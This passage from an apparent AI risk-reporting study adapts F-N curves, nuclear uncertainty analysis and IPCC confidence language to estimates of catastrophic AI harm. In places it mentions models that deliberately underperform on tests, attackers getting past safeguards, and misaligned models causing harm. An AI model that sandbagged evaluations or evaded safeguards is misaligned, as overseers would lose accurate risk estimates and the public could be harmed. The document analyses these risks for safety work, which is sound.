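Here $\beta$ is lower when exposure is involuntary and brings people little benefit, and $k$ represents aversion to large accidents. With $\beta = 0.03$, $k = 3$ and 1,000 sites, $C$ is 0.001, which gives the Dutch line. With a single site, $C$ is 1 and the limit becomes $1/N^2$. A developer could argue that this looser limit should apply to its model because the model is more like a national industry than a filling station. The example would still exceed it, by about 1% at 10 deaths, a factor of 100 at 1,000 deaths and a factor of a million at a million deaths.

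The looser limit would still reflect what one country accepts for its own people. British ministers could accept the Canvey Island risk on behalf of residents who could vote them out. People in Kenya or Peru have no comparable say over a risk that an American company and its regulators accept.

A limit on individual risk does not limit total deaths, which also depend on how many people are exposed. HSE regards a yearly chance of death of one in a million as the upper edge of the broadly acceptable region. A model that created that risk for each of eight billion people would kill 8,000 people a year on average. TU Delft makes a similar point with a car that has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing a death. A thousand such cars would cause an average of one death a century, and 10 million would cause 100 a year, although the risk from each car is the same.

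It is also hard to decide where the curve should end on the right. The amount of gas in an industrial site's tanks and the number of people nearby limit its largest plausible accident, and HSE's inspectors used that maximum in their quick calculations. For a model that acts worldwide, the only firm maximum is the death of everyone alive. At eight billion deaths, the Dutch line would allow one event in about $6 \times 10^{22}$ years, which is trillions of times the age of the universe. The extended British line would allow only one in 800 billion years.

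No evidence could show that a model meets such a limit, and estimates this low can be very inaccurate. Wellock recounts that, in a dispute around 1970, General Electric put the probability of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

A criterion line can have cut-offs, such as a minimum frequency at which it stops falling. If the line flattened at one in a million per year, developers would at least face a limit that people could debate, but the same limit would apply to a million deaths and to extinction. When reporting risk, a developer can avoid choosing a cut-off by ending the curve with a separate figure for extinction and explaining where that figure came from.

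Several developers also expose the same public to risk. In principle, a regulator could combine their curves by summing the frequencies at each number of deaths. Jonkman and colleagues did this for the Dutch areas protected by dikes, assuming, as a first approximation, that no two areas flood in the same event. They call this assumption doubtful because the 1953 flood broke through in about 140 places and affected about ten of today's protected areas.

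Models can also fail together. Suppose each of five developers has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 200 people. Adding their curves gives a 1-in-200 chance of at least 200 deaths and no chance of more than 200. If one method of getting round safeguards worked on all five models and led to all five attacks at once, the correct curve would show a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. That curve would extend to five times as many deaths as any developer's own curve, so someone other than the developers would have to draw it.

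Dividing a common limit among developers would have the same drawback as the Shapley split. Each new competitor would shrink everyone's share, so a model could go from passing to failing without changing.

### Risk tiers for AI

Proposals for AI have so far relied more on tiers than on curves. In a June 2025 memo from the Oxford expert meeting, Caputo and colleagues recommend sorting models into tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm wherever researchers can estimate both. The tiers might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", with developers choosing safeguards for each in advance.

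In the memo's illustration, minor harm might be acceptable at a probability of 85% but not 95%, and serious harm at 1% but not 5%. The illustration gives no time period and doesn't define "serious", though the memo says each category should correspond to a quantitative measure. The memo names cybersecurity as one field where this approach may work, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and organisations already report many incidents.

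TU Delft notes that grids of likelihood against severity do not generally add up the effects of several possible events. A developer with a 5% chance of serious harm could therefore describe it as five separate scenarios with a 1% chance each, and every one would be in the acceptable tier. On an F-N curve, the five would add up to 5% again, so tiers would be harder to manipulate if they applied to the cumulative frequency at each severity level.

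Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, so that measurement error does not put a model near a boundary in too low a tier. The buffer would be larger where estimates are less reliable and where the harm is more severe. For example, if estimates for mass-casualty attacks could be ten times too low, a tier with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would admit only models estimated below 1 in 100,000. On a logarithmic graph, this moves the boundary down by one power of ten.

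Other industries already use fixed numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the US rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. They recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds now but use them mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer could choose a limit on the F-N graph, estimate how capable a model would have to be for its curve to cross that limit, and require stronger safeguards for models at or above that level.

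Koessler and colleagues do not want decisions to rest on a threshold alone. They warn that relying on one this way could give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. If the threshold were a line on an F-N graph, a developer whose curve was slightly too high at 1,000 deaths would know exactly which frequency estimate to lower, and by how much.

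## Reporting a numerical range

The frequencies on an F-N curve are estimates, and a single line does not show whether they could be wrong by 10% or by a factor of 100. A developer can show this by publishing a range around each estimate. Readers then need to know what kind of uncertainty the range covers and what the central estimate represents.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even if a developer knew for certain that its model leads to an average of five serious cyberattacks a year, the number would still vary from year to year by chance. If the attacks happened independently, more than nine years in ten would have between two and nine attacks. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty.

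In practice the developer does not know the average, which might be one attack a year or 25. Analysts call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Research can reduce it but cannot remove the variation that comes from chance.

The two kinds of range are written the same way. "Two to nine attacks" could describe a well-understood risk that varies from year to year or a steady risk that is poorly understood. For a rare catastrophe, the probability already expresses chance, so a range around it, such as 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, expresses lack of knowledge.

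### Parameters, models and omissions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed advice on lack of knowledge for reactor operators. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), which the commission revised in 2017, distinguishes three kinds:

- parameter uncertainty, about the value of an input, such as how often a pump fails
- model uncertainty, where experts have several reasonable ways to represent something and do not agree on the best
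- completeness uncertainty, about risks that the analysis leaves out

All three kinds of uncertainty affect the cybercrime calculation by Anterola and colleagues. The yearly number of ransomware attempts is an uncertain parameter. The success rate depends on the model, and is 60% if taken from a simulated attack or 8.4% if calculated by multiplying the success probabilities of the steps in a different attack. The calculation omits any attack outside its ten types.

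NRC recommends treating parameter and model uncertainty differently. Analysts give an uncertain parameter a probability distribution, which shows how plausible they find each value. For an uncertain model, they usually pick one version and rerun the calculation with the alternatives to see whether the decision would change. Averaging the results would be less informative, since the average of 60% and 8.4% is about 34%, which neither method supports.

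For a known omission, analysts can calculate a deliberately pessimistic upper bound. They may drop an accident sequence that contributes less than 1% of the total, if everything they drop adds up to less than 5%. The combined limit stops them from dropping a large risk by splitting it into many small ones. Analysts can't calculate a bound for an omission nobody has thought of, so the commission relies on safety margins instead.

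The commission also expects parameters to be more uncertain for new reactor designs, which have no operating history. Every AI model also lacks an operating history when it is released.

### Mean, median and most likely value

Nuclear analysts commonly summarise a distribution by its mean and its 5th and 95th percentiles. They consider it 90% likely that the true value lies between the two percentiles, and split the remaining 10% equally between values below and above that range.

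Many of these distributions are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Suppose a developer's median estimate $m$ for the yearly frequency of an attack is 1 in 100,000, and its 95th percentile is ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

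$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 10}{1.645} \approx 1.40, \qquad \text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 2.7\,m.$$

The mean is about 1 in 37,500. The most likely value, or mode, is $m\,e^{-\sigma^2}$, which is about 1 in 710,000. A developer could call the mean, median or mode its central estimate, and the mean is 19 times the mode. Confusion between them could easily arise in AI risk modelling, because Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and treat it as the mode. A developer therefore has to state which one it is reporting.

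The gap between mean and median grows quickly as the range widens.

| 95th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median | Percentile at which the mean falls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 63rd |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76th |
| 30 | 8.5 | 85th |
| 100 | 50 | 92nd |

A good reason to prefer the mean is that it gives the overall chance of an event. If the yearly probability of an attack is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, the chance of an attack next year is the average of the two, about 1 in 20,000. The NRC compares mean risk estimates with its safety goals, and in typical reactor studies the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles.

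The mean depends heavily on the highest values, which are usually the least certain. For a lognormal distribution, if the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, the mean is above the 95th percentile and falls outside a range that ends there. Publishing the median as well adds only one number and shows how much the highest values affect the mean.

### Carrying ranges through a calculation

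A risk estimate combines many uncertain inputs. Multiplying all the highest values gives a result much less likely than any one of them, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the risk, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. It then averages the results to get the mean and sorts them from lowest to highest to find the percentiles. The 500th result is roughly the 5th percentile, and the 9,500th is roughly the 95th.

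The error in the mean that comes from using a limited number of draws is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the results and $n$ is the number of draws. Four times as many draws halve this error. They add no knowledge about the inputs, however, so a simulation with a million draws can still give a badly wrong answer.

A common mistake is to draw values separately for inputs that depend on the same evidence. NRC gives the example of a system that fails only if two valves both fail to open. Engineers estimate the failure probability $X$ of both valves from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one, it is too low for the other. The correct average for the system is

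$$E(X^2) = E(X)^2 + \text{Var}(X),$$

while separate draws give only $E(X)^2$. With the commission's numbers, separate draws give about 2.3 failures in a million and the correct figure is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as many. (The match with the lognormal ratio above is a coincidence.) The variance, which measures the spread of the results, is about 50 times too small, so the error makes the range much too narrow as well as too low.

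An AI developer might rely on a model's refusals and on a monitoring system, both of which depend on how well attackers can disguise their requests. Suppose the developer thinks that both safeguards fail 1% of the time against less skilled attackers and 30% of the time against more skilled ones, and that the two cases are equally likely. If the failures are otherwise unrelated, both safeguards fail at once either 0.01% or 9% of the time, which averages about 4.5%. Sampling the two failure rates separately would give an average of 2.4%. Half of the samples would pair a 1% rate with a 30% rate, giving a joint failure rate of 0.3%, which is impossible because both safeguards face the same attackers.

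NRC also suggests a floor of 1 in 100,000 for the combined probability of several human errors in a sequence. Analysts should not use a lower figure to dismiss a sequence unless they have studied in detail how the errors could be connected, since a single cause, such as an operator falling ill, could explain them all. A developer that multiplied the 5% failure rates of five safeguards would get 1 in 3.2 million. Under a similar floor, the developer would have to explain why the five could not fail for the same reason.

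### The Lewis committee

WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study that made F-N curves prominent, gave its results an uncertainty of a factor of five. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, were sure that the study greatly understated its error bounds, but they could not say by how much, or whether its probability of a core meltdown was too high or too low. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of common-cause failures.

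One calculation concerned the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. One of the study's two models treated the failures as unrelated, which gave 1 in a trillion. The other assumed that when one rod fails, all of them fail 1% of the time, which gave 1 in a million. The study's team took the geometric mean:

$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}.$$

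An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Where data are this scarce, they preferred to publish an upper and a lower bound rather than a single number.

They also criticised the team for studying two reactors in detail and extending the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. A developer would make a similar mistake if it tested one version of a model thoroughly and gave later versions the same range. Some readers had mistaken the study's medians for means and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did.

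The regulator responded in January 1979 with a policy statement (NRC, 1979). The commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part most people had read, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the commission's conclusion that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its range too narrow by a factor of 13. If so, the study overstated both the risk from reactors and the precision of its estimate.

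In April 1989, NRC published a draft of NUREG-1150, the successor to WASH-1400, and asked for a peer review. The draft covered five named plants. For some questions, NUREG-1150 included several alternative models and weighted each by its credibility, so that disagreement about models affected the final range. According to NRC, this is still unusual, and most analysts choose one model and test the alternatives separately. But NRC now expects operators to identify the uncertainties that could change a decision, which readers of WASH-1400 had to work out for themselves.

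### Two successes in ten trials

AI tests often have very few trials. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 56%. The upper limit is the success rate $p$ at which a model would be unlucky enough to get two or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k} = 0.025.$$

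The lower limit is the success rate at which a model would get two or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The table uses the same method for other results.

| Successes | Trials | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 6 | 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

The first row matters most for safety because a developer that sees no dangerous behaviour in ten trials has not ruled out a rate of 30%.

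A simulation needs a full distribution to draw from, and an interval of this kind does not provide one. NRC therefore recommends Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief and adjust it to the evidence. If a developer starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible, 2 successes in 10 attempts give a mean of 25% and a 95% range of 6% to 52%.

The range reflects only chance variation within the test. With 10,000 trials, the range would shrink to almost nothing, but the developer still would not know how often the model could break into a real company.

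If the intervals are carried through the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, with their $500 billion baseline, the harm added by public access would be $58–76 billion a year for Mythos Preview and $51–67 billion for GPT-5.5. Uncertainty about worldwide cybercrime has a much larger effect on the size of the risk, but it affects both models equally. Which model looks more dangerous therefore depends on the test result, and because the two ranges overlap, luck in the test could change the order.

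### Pooling experts who disagree

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. The mean of their answers is 3.4%, the geometric mean is 0.2% and the median is 0.1%. Two developers could interview the same experts and publish figures more than 30 times apart. Either figure alone would also omit the most important finding, that the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

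Pooling ranges can hide disagreement too. If one expert gives a range of 0.01% to 0.1% and another gives 1% to 10%, averaging the endpoints produces a range of about 0.5% to 5%, which excludes everything the first expert considers likely. A simulation can instead pick one expert at random for each draw and sample from that expert's distribution. This gives a range of roughly 0.01% to 8%, and a graph of the results would have two separate peaks.

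Murray and colleagues use this second approach in their cyber models and give each expert equal weight. The method keeps disagreement visible, but it depends on how well each expert judges their own uncertainty. For one step of a ransomware attack, running malicious code on the victim's computers, the researchers estimated a 50% chance of success, with a range of 20% to 90%. An outside expert, responding to a version that the researchers had deliberately falsified, suggested 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%. The central estimates are close, but the researchers' range is almost twice as wide as the expert's.

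Agreement between simulated experts is weaker evidence than agreement between real ones. The five simulated experts are one AI model given five different biographies, so an error in the model's knowledge could affect all five answers. Treating those answers as independent would make the range too narrow.

### Where AI risk models lack ranges

The best current models for AI risk still cover only part of the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues give distributions to their parameters, but they do not weight alternative models, and they assume that no attack succeeds by a route outside their attack chains, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Their simulation also draws a value for each step of an attack separately within each expert's answers. An expert who is unsure how useful AI is to criminals in general would probably be wrong in the same direction about different steps, but in the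 simulation a high draw for one step will often cancel out a low draw for another.

Anterola and colleagues have a published interval for the baseline but use single values for most other inputs. They also ignore correlation between the stages of an attack. Their release multipliers need ranges most, because they determine whether vetted access meets the $1 billion limit.

Developers could start with the inputs that contribute most to the risk. The engineering standard that the NRC endorses has three levels of detail. The lowest accepts a single estimate with either a rough interval or a written discussion of its uncertainty, the middle requires distributions for the significant inputs, and the highest requires them for every input. The middle level seems a reasonable aim for an AI developer, since readers would learn almost nothing from a distribution for an input that contributes 0.1% of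 the risk.

### Safety margins

A company can also use uncertainty to set a stricter limit instead of publishing a range. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for models that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that attackers bypass. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

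Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer for risk tiers. With a similar tenfold margin below a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the company in the lognormal example passes if it uses its median and fails if it uses its mean. The protection this margin gives also depends on how wide the range is. In the example, the company can be 95% confident that the true risk is below the limit. If the 95th percentile were 100 times the median, the same margin would give only 79% confidence.

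A margin is difficult to judge without the range it is based on. It is still useful for a decision, because the company must state in advance how much doubt it will tolerate. It is less useful to someone comparing two companies, who would see that both passed but not how uncertain either company's estimate was.

### Unknown failure modes

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies plan for the threats they understand and make little allowance for the rest. They reviewed five frameworks, the most recent from March 2025, and found that none provided for putting probabilities on risks. Their argument also challenges numerical ranges, because a 90% range for a list of scenarios will miss the true total more than 10% of the time if the list leaves out something important.

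They expect this problem to be worse for AI than for bridges or reactors. A capable model might deliberately do badly on a test, and a system that searches hard for weaknesses will find the 1% that its defenders overlooked. Murray and colleagues accept part of this, writing that if their models included the chance that tests understate what an AI can do, it would outweigh every other input.

One reply is that no analysis is ever complete. Lewis and colleagues thought that analysts should aim to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. Engineers who know every pipe in a reactor may be able to show this, but AI developers are in a weaker position to claim it because they cannot yet explain much of what their models do.

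Omissions can also make an estimate too high. Lewis and colleagues criticised WASH-1400 for leaving out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and AI risk models could similarly overlook how defenders would adapt to new attacks. The true risk therefore may not be higher than the estimate, but the range is still overconfident because omissions in either direction add uncertainty.

Past errors can help correct some of the overconfidence. Suppose a developer's 90% ranges for common cybercrime have contained the true value only 60% of the time. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, the developer's ranges should be almost twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, so a factor of 10 on either side becomes a factor of about 90. There is no such record for catastrophes, and a correction based on phishing estimates may be too small for estimates of an engineered epidemic.

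Collman and colleagues still want companies to publish estimates that include unknown threats, even if these are guesses. The Lewis committee, however, recommended stating the limits of knowledge without pressure to quantify what cannot be quantified. If developers report a separate allowance for unlisted scenarios, readers can tell such a guess from the evidence. For example, if a developer reported a mean of 1 in 37,500 for its listed scenarios and a guess of 1 in 10,000 for everything else, readers would see that it attributes most of the risk to events it cannot describe.

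## Stating the strength of the evidence in words

Two developers could both report a yearly probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, one after two years of laboratory trials and the other after an afternoon's discussion among its staff. The second developer should probably have given a wider range. Readers can't tell that from the range alone, so they also need a description of the evidence.

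The best-known system for stating the strength of evidence in words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC rates how well the evidence supports a finding separately from how probable an outcome is.

### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out rules for stating the strength of evidence in words. Lead authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this choice, but stronger evidence and closer agreement should lead to higher confidence. If evidence is limited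 and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings and give no confidence level.

Likelihood has its own scale, which ties words to probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
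| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% probability is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once. "About as likely as not" means a probability near one half, and authors may not use it to express a lack of knowledge. Under the note, a numerical range or a full distribution is preferable to a word when authors know enough to give one.

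The likelihood and confidence scales measure different things. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with very high confidence.

Authors may state the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high, and they then need not mention confidence. With weaker evidence, they might give only an order of magnitude, or only whether something will rise or fall, and add a confidence level if they can. For a process that scientists barely understand, they describe only the evidence and the level of agreement.

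In every case, authors have to explain in the text how they reached their judgement. The note also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that members write down their own assessments before discussion starts, which a developer's risk team could do with almost no extra work.

### How readers interpret the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's likelihood terms as the panel intends. They had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

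One group saw only the sentences. A second group could also open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term in the sentence, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one. The table below compares the first two groups with the last two.

| Term | IPCC range | Median estimate, words only in the sentence | Median estimate, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
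| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and without numbers their median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. Printing numbers beside the words cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. Defining the words in a separate table helped much less. Even when readers could open the table with a click, only 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%.

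The wording of the sentences may explain some of the error at the low end. The researchers changed four sentences to test each term equally often, and some became double negatives, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. But readers also underestimated "very likely" in sentences that were straightforward.

A larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. It reports that putting numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning and made interpretations more similar across languages, which would matter for an international standard on AI. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations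 for the most extreme terms.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting, recommended printing a range beside every term and moving the boundaries to match ordinary usage, without overlaps. When researchers drew new boundaries from American readers' answers, about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations fell within them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's boundaries. Most interpretations still fell outside the new boundaries, so better definitions alone would not make a word a reliable substitute for a number.

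These experiments tested members of the public, not regulators, and none of the terms stood for a probability as low as 1 in 100,000, so the results don't show how far people would misread "very low" in an AI risk report. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers interpret likelihood terms differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, so readers might take "unlikely" to mean a different probability for phishing than for an epidemic.

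### Criticisms and revisions

IPCC reports have not always used the scales consistently. In the 2007 report, the working group on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts used a mix of likelihood and confidence, and the group on cutting emissions used only evidence and agreement. Confidence levels then also had probabilities attached, which made them easy to mistake for likelihoods.

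The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010. It recommended that all three IPCC working groups use the same qualitative scale, explain their ratings, and give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. The IPCC adopted these ideas in its 2010 guidance note and removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

The confusion has continued, according to *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three special reports that the IPCC published after its fifth assessment. It notes criticism that authors applied the revised rules inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. The rule that lets authors leave out the confidence level when they state a likelihood probably contributes to this, because a reader who sees only "likely" has to know the convention to realise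 that the evidence is strong.

The scheme can also draw attention away from unlikely but severe outcomes. Evidence about a disaster that has never happened is usually thin, so authors can rarely give its likelihood. Under the note, they should also present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues had already argued in a 2007 article that IPCC reports emphasised consensus and should say more about structural weaknesses in climate models.

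The 2010 note partly addresses this by asking authors to describe the extremes of a distribution, with numbers where possible, because an improbable outcome can still have enormous effects. The exception for areas of major concern also allows such findings. In 2021 the IPCC stated with low confidence that it could not rule out a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. The panel could not say how probable this was, but planners of a flood barrier would still want to know about it.

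The IPCC still uses the 2010 note in its current assessment cycle, which began in 2023. Its *Background material* (2026), written for workshops held that February, cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. The workshops aimed in part to recommend how systematic reviews of research could improve the assessment of uncertainty, so changes may follow.

### Verbal ratings in AI reports

AI developers use similar words without a published scale. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The word had not changed although the risk had gone up, and the statement does not quantify the increase. The "low" rating that followed in August also had no probability attached.

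Anthropic attributed the August change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. This could mean the company thought catastrophe had become more probable, or that it trusted its evidence less. The two are connected, because a wider range can raise the mean even if the median stays the same. But a reader who sees a single word can't tell how much of the change came from the incidents and how much from doubt about the tests.

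*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's reconstruction of the August report, gives two caveats to Anthropic's claim about known misalignment. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests is hard to detect, and the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident when it published. Both caveats would fit naturally in a confidence rating.

The IPCC's likelihood terms are too coarse for catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale could mean a probability as high as 10%. Even the lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. Developers who want to describe these risks in words would need terms that distinguish powers of ten. For example, a standard could define "low" as a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, for a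 stated severity level, and require developers to give the range beside the word every time.

International guidance does not supply such a scale. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published guidance on responsible AI that advises companies to set thresholds for "low, medium, high severity and likelihood". The OECD leaves the thresholds to each company and says that severity depends on context. One company's "medium" could therefore be another's "high", and the same problem applies to a "moderate" rating under the EU's Code of Practice.

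The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by an international group of experts, expresses uncertainty in ordinary prose. The 2026 edition, published on 3 February, describes technical safeguards as improving but with significant limitations, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. An update to the previous edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) refers to "important evidence gaps" about how well safeguards work in the real world. The update also gives figures for test results, such as a success rate of about half for skilled attackers given ten attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Prose like this can explain why the evidence is weak, but it gives readers no consistent way to compare the strength of evidence across risks.

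Some researchers think that governments should rely less on estimates of probability and severity. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's blog, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out that we may know a model can help with some cyber tasks without knowing how many more attacks will follow. They describe a guide that recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities and keeping the ability to adapt. A government can do this and still ask developers for estimates, and a confidence rating would help it decide how much weight to give them.

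### A number with its evidence

An entry in a risk report could put the number and the description of the evidence side by side, as in this invented example.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | At least one attack within a year that kills 50 or more people and would not have happened without the model |
| Conditions | Version 3, public access, safeguards in force at release |
| Probability (mean) | About 1 in 40,000 |
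| 90% range | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, if testers found the main ways round the safeguards |
| Confidence | Low (limited evidence, medium agreement) |
| Main reason the figure could be wrong | Only 40 people tested the safeguards. If they missed an easy way round, the probability could be about 1 in 1,000 |

The last row is the most useful for deciding what to do next, because it identifies the test that could change the estimate most. It also makes the rating easier to check, because an outsider can question whether 40 testers were enough but has little basis for questioning the word "low" alone.

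The entry breaks the IPCC's rule, which does not allow a precise probability at low confidence. Under the 2010 note, the developer could give an order of magnitude, such as "around 1 in 100,000", and a confidence level. The rule is well motivated, since people may quote the number without the confidence level. But developers will seldom have high confidence in an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened, so applying the rule strictly would leave most of their entries without a probability. Rounding the number and always printing the confidence level beside it seems a reasonable compromise. Leaving the level out when confidence is high, as the IPCC allows, would make the entries harder to compare.

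Confidence ratings would also need to be standardised. Of two teams with the same 40 testers, one could call its evidence "limited" and the other "medium", and the IPCC's flexible grid would permit both. A reporting standard could define the terms by the kind of evidence, for example by reserving "robust" for estimates that agree with both controlled trials and records of real incidents. An independent reviewer could then assign the rating.

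For risks that depend on a chain of events, the 2010 note recommends rating causes and effects separately. A developer might have low confidence in its estimate of whether a model is misaligned, but high confidence that a misaligned model controlling a power grid could cause many deaths. A single rating for the whole chain would hide the high-confidence judgement, which is a strong reason to keep the model away from power grids.

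### Why low confidence does not make a risk smaller

Mastrandrea and colleagues state that confidence is not a probability, so multiplying a risk estimate by it is unjustified. A manager who reads in the example that the company has low confidence in the figure of 1 in 40,000 therefore has no reason to halve it to 1 in 80,000. Halving the risk would be a mistake even if the manager had a real probability that the analysis was sound.

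Let $c$ be the probability that the analysis is sound, $p$ the risk if it is, and $q$ the risk if it is not. The overall risk is

$$P = c\,p + (1 - c)\,q.$$

Multiplying $p$ by $c$ leaves out the second term, which amounts to assuming that the model is harmless if the analysis is wrong. In the example, the analysis would be wrong if testers had missed an easy way round the safeguards, and the risk would then be about 1 in 1,000. If there is a 90% chance that the analysis is sound,

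$$P = 0.9 \times \frac{1}{40{,}000} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}000}.$$

A 10% chance that the analysis is wrong makes the estimated risk about five times higher. The risk could fall if the analysis was too pessimistic, but it cannot fall below zero and could rise much further. Lowering the estimate when confidence is low would also reward developers for testing less, since the company with the weakest evidence would report the smallest risk.

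Automatically raising the figure whenever confidence is low would also be wrong, because if the developer has already included the chance of a missed weakness, as in the second calculation, raising it again would count the same doubt twice. The entry therefore has to state which doubts the number includes. In the example, the developer could either keep 1 in 40,000 and state its assumption that the testers missed nothing important, or publish 1 in 8,000 and explain how it chose the 10%.

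## What to report when harm cannot be estimated

When the evidence is too weak to support even a low-confidence probability of harm, a developer can instead report a surrogate measure, a quantity that is easier to estimate than harm. Nuclear regulators have relied on surrogates for decades.

### Core damage in place of deaths

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals concern deaths. As NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts, the commission decided in 1986 that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to either of two risks:

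- for people within a mile of the plant, the risk of dying in an accident
- for people within 10 miles, the risk of dying of cancer

To calculate these deaths, an operator would have to model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation on health. Operators usually report the frequencies of two earlier events instead. Core damage frequency is how often an accident would severely damage the reactor's fuel, and the guideline is no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could leave, and the guideline is no more than 1 in 100,000 a year.

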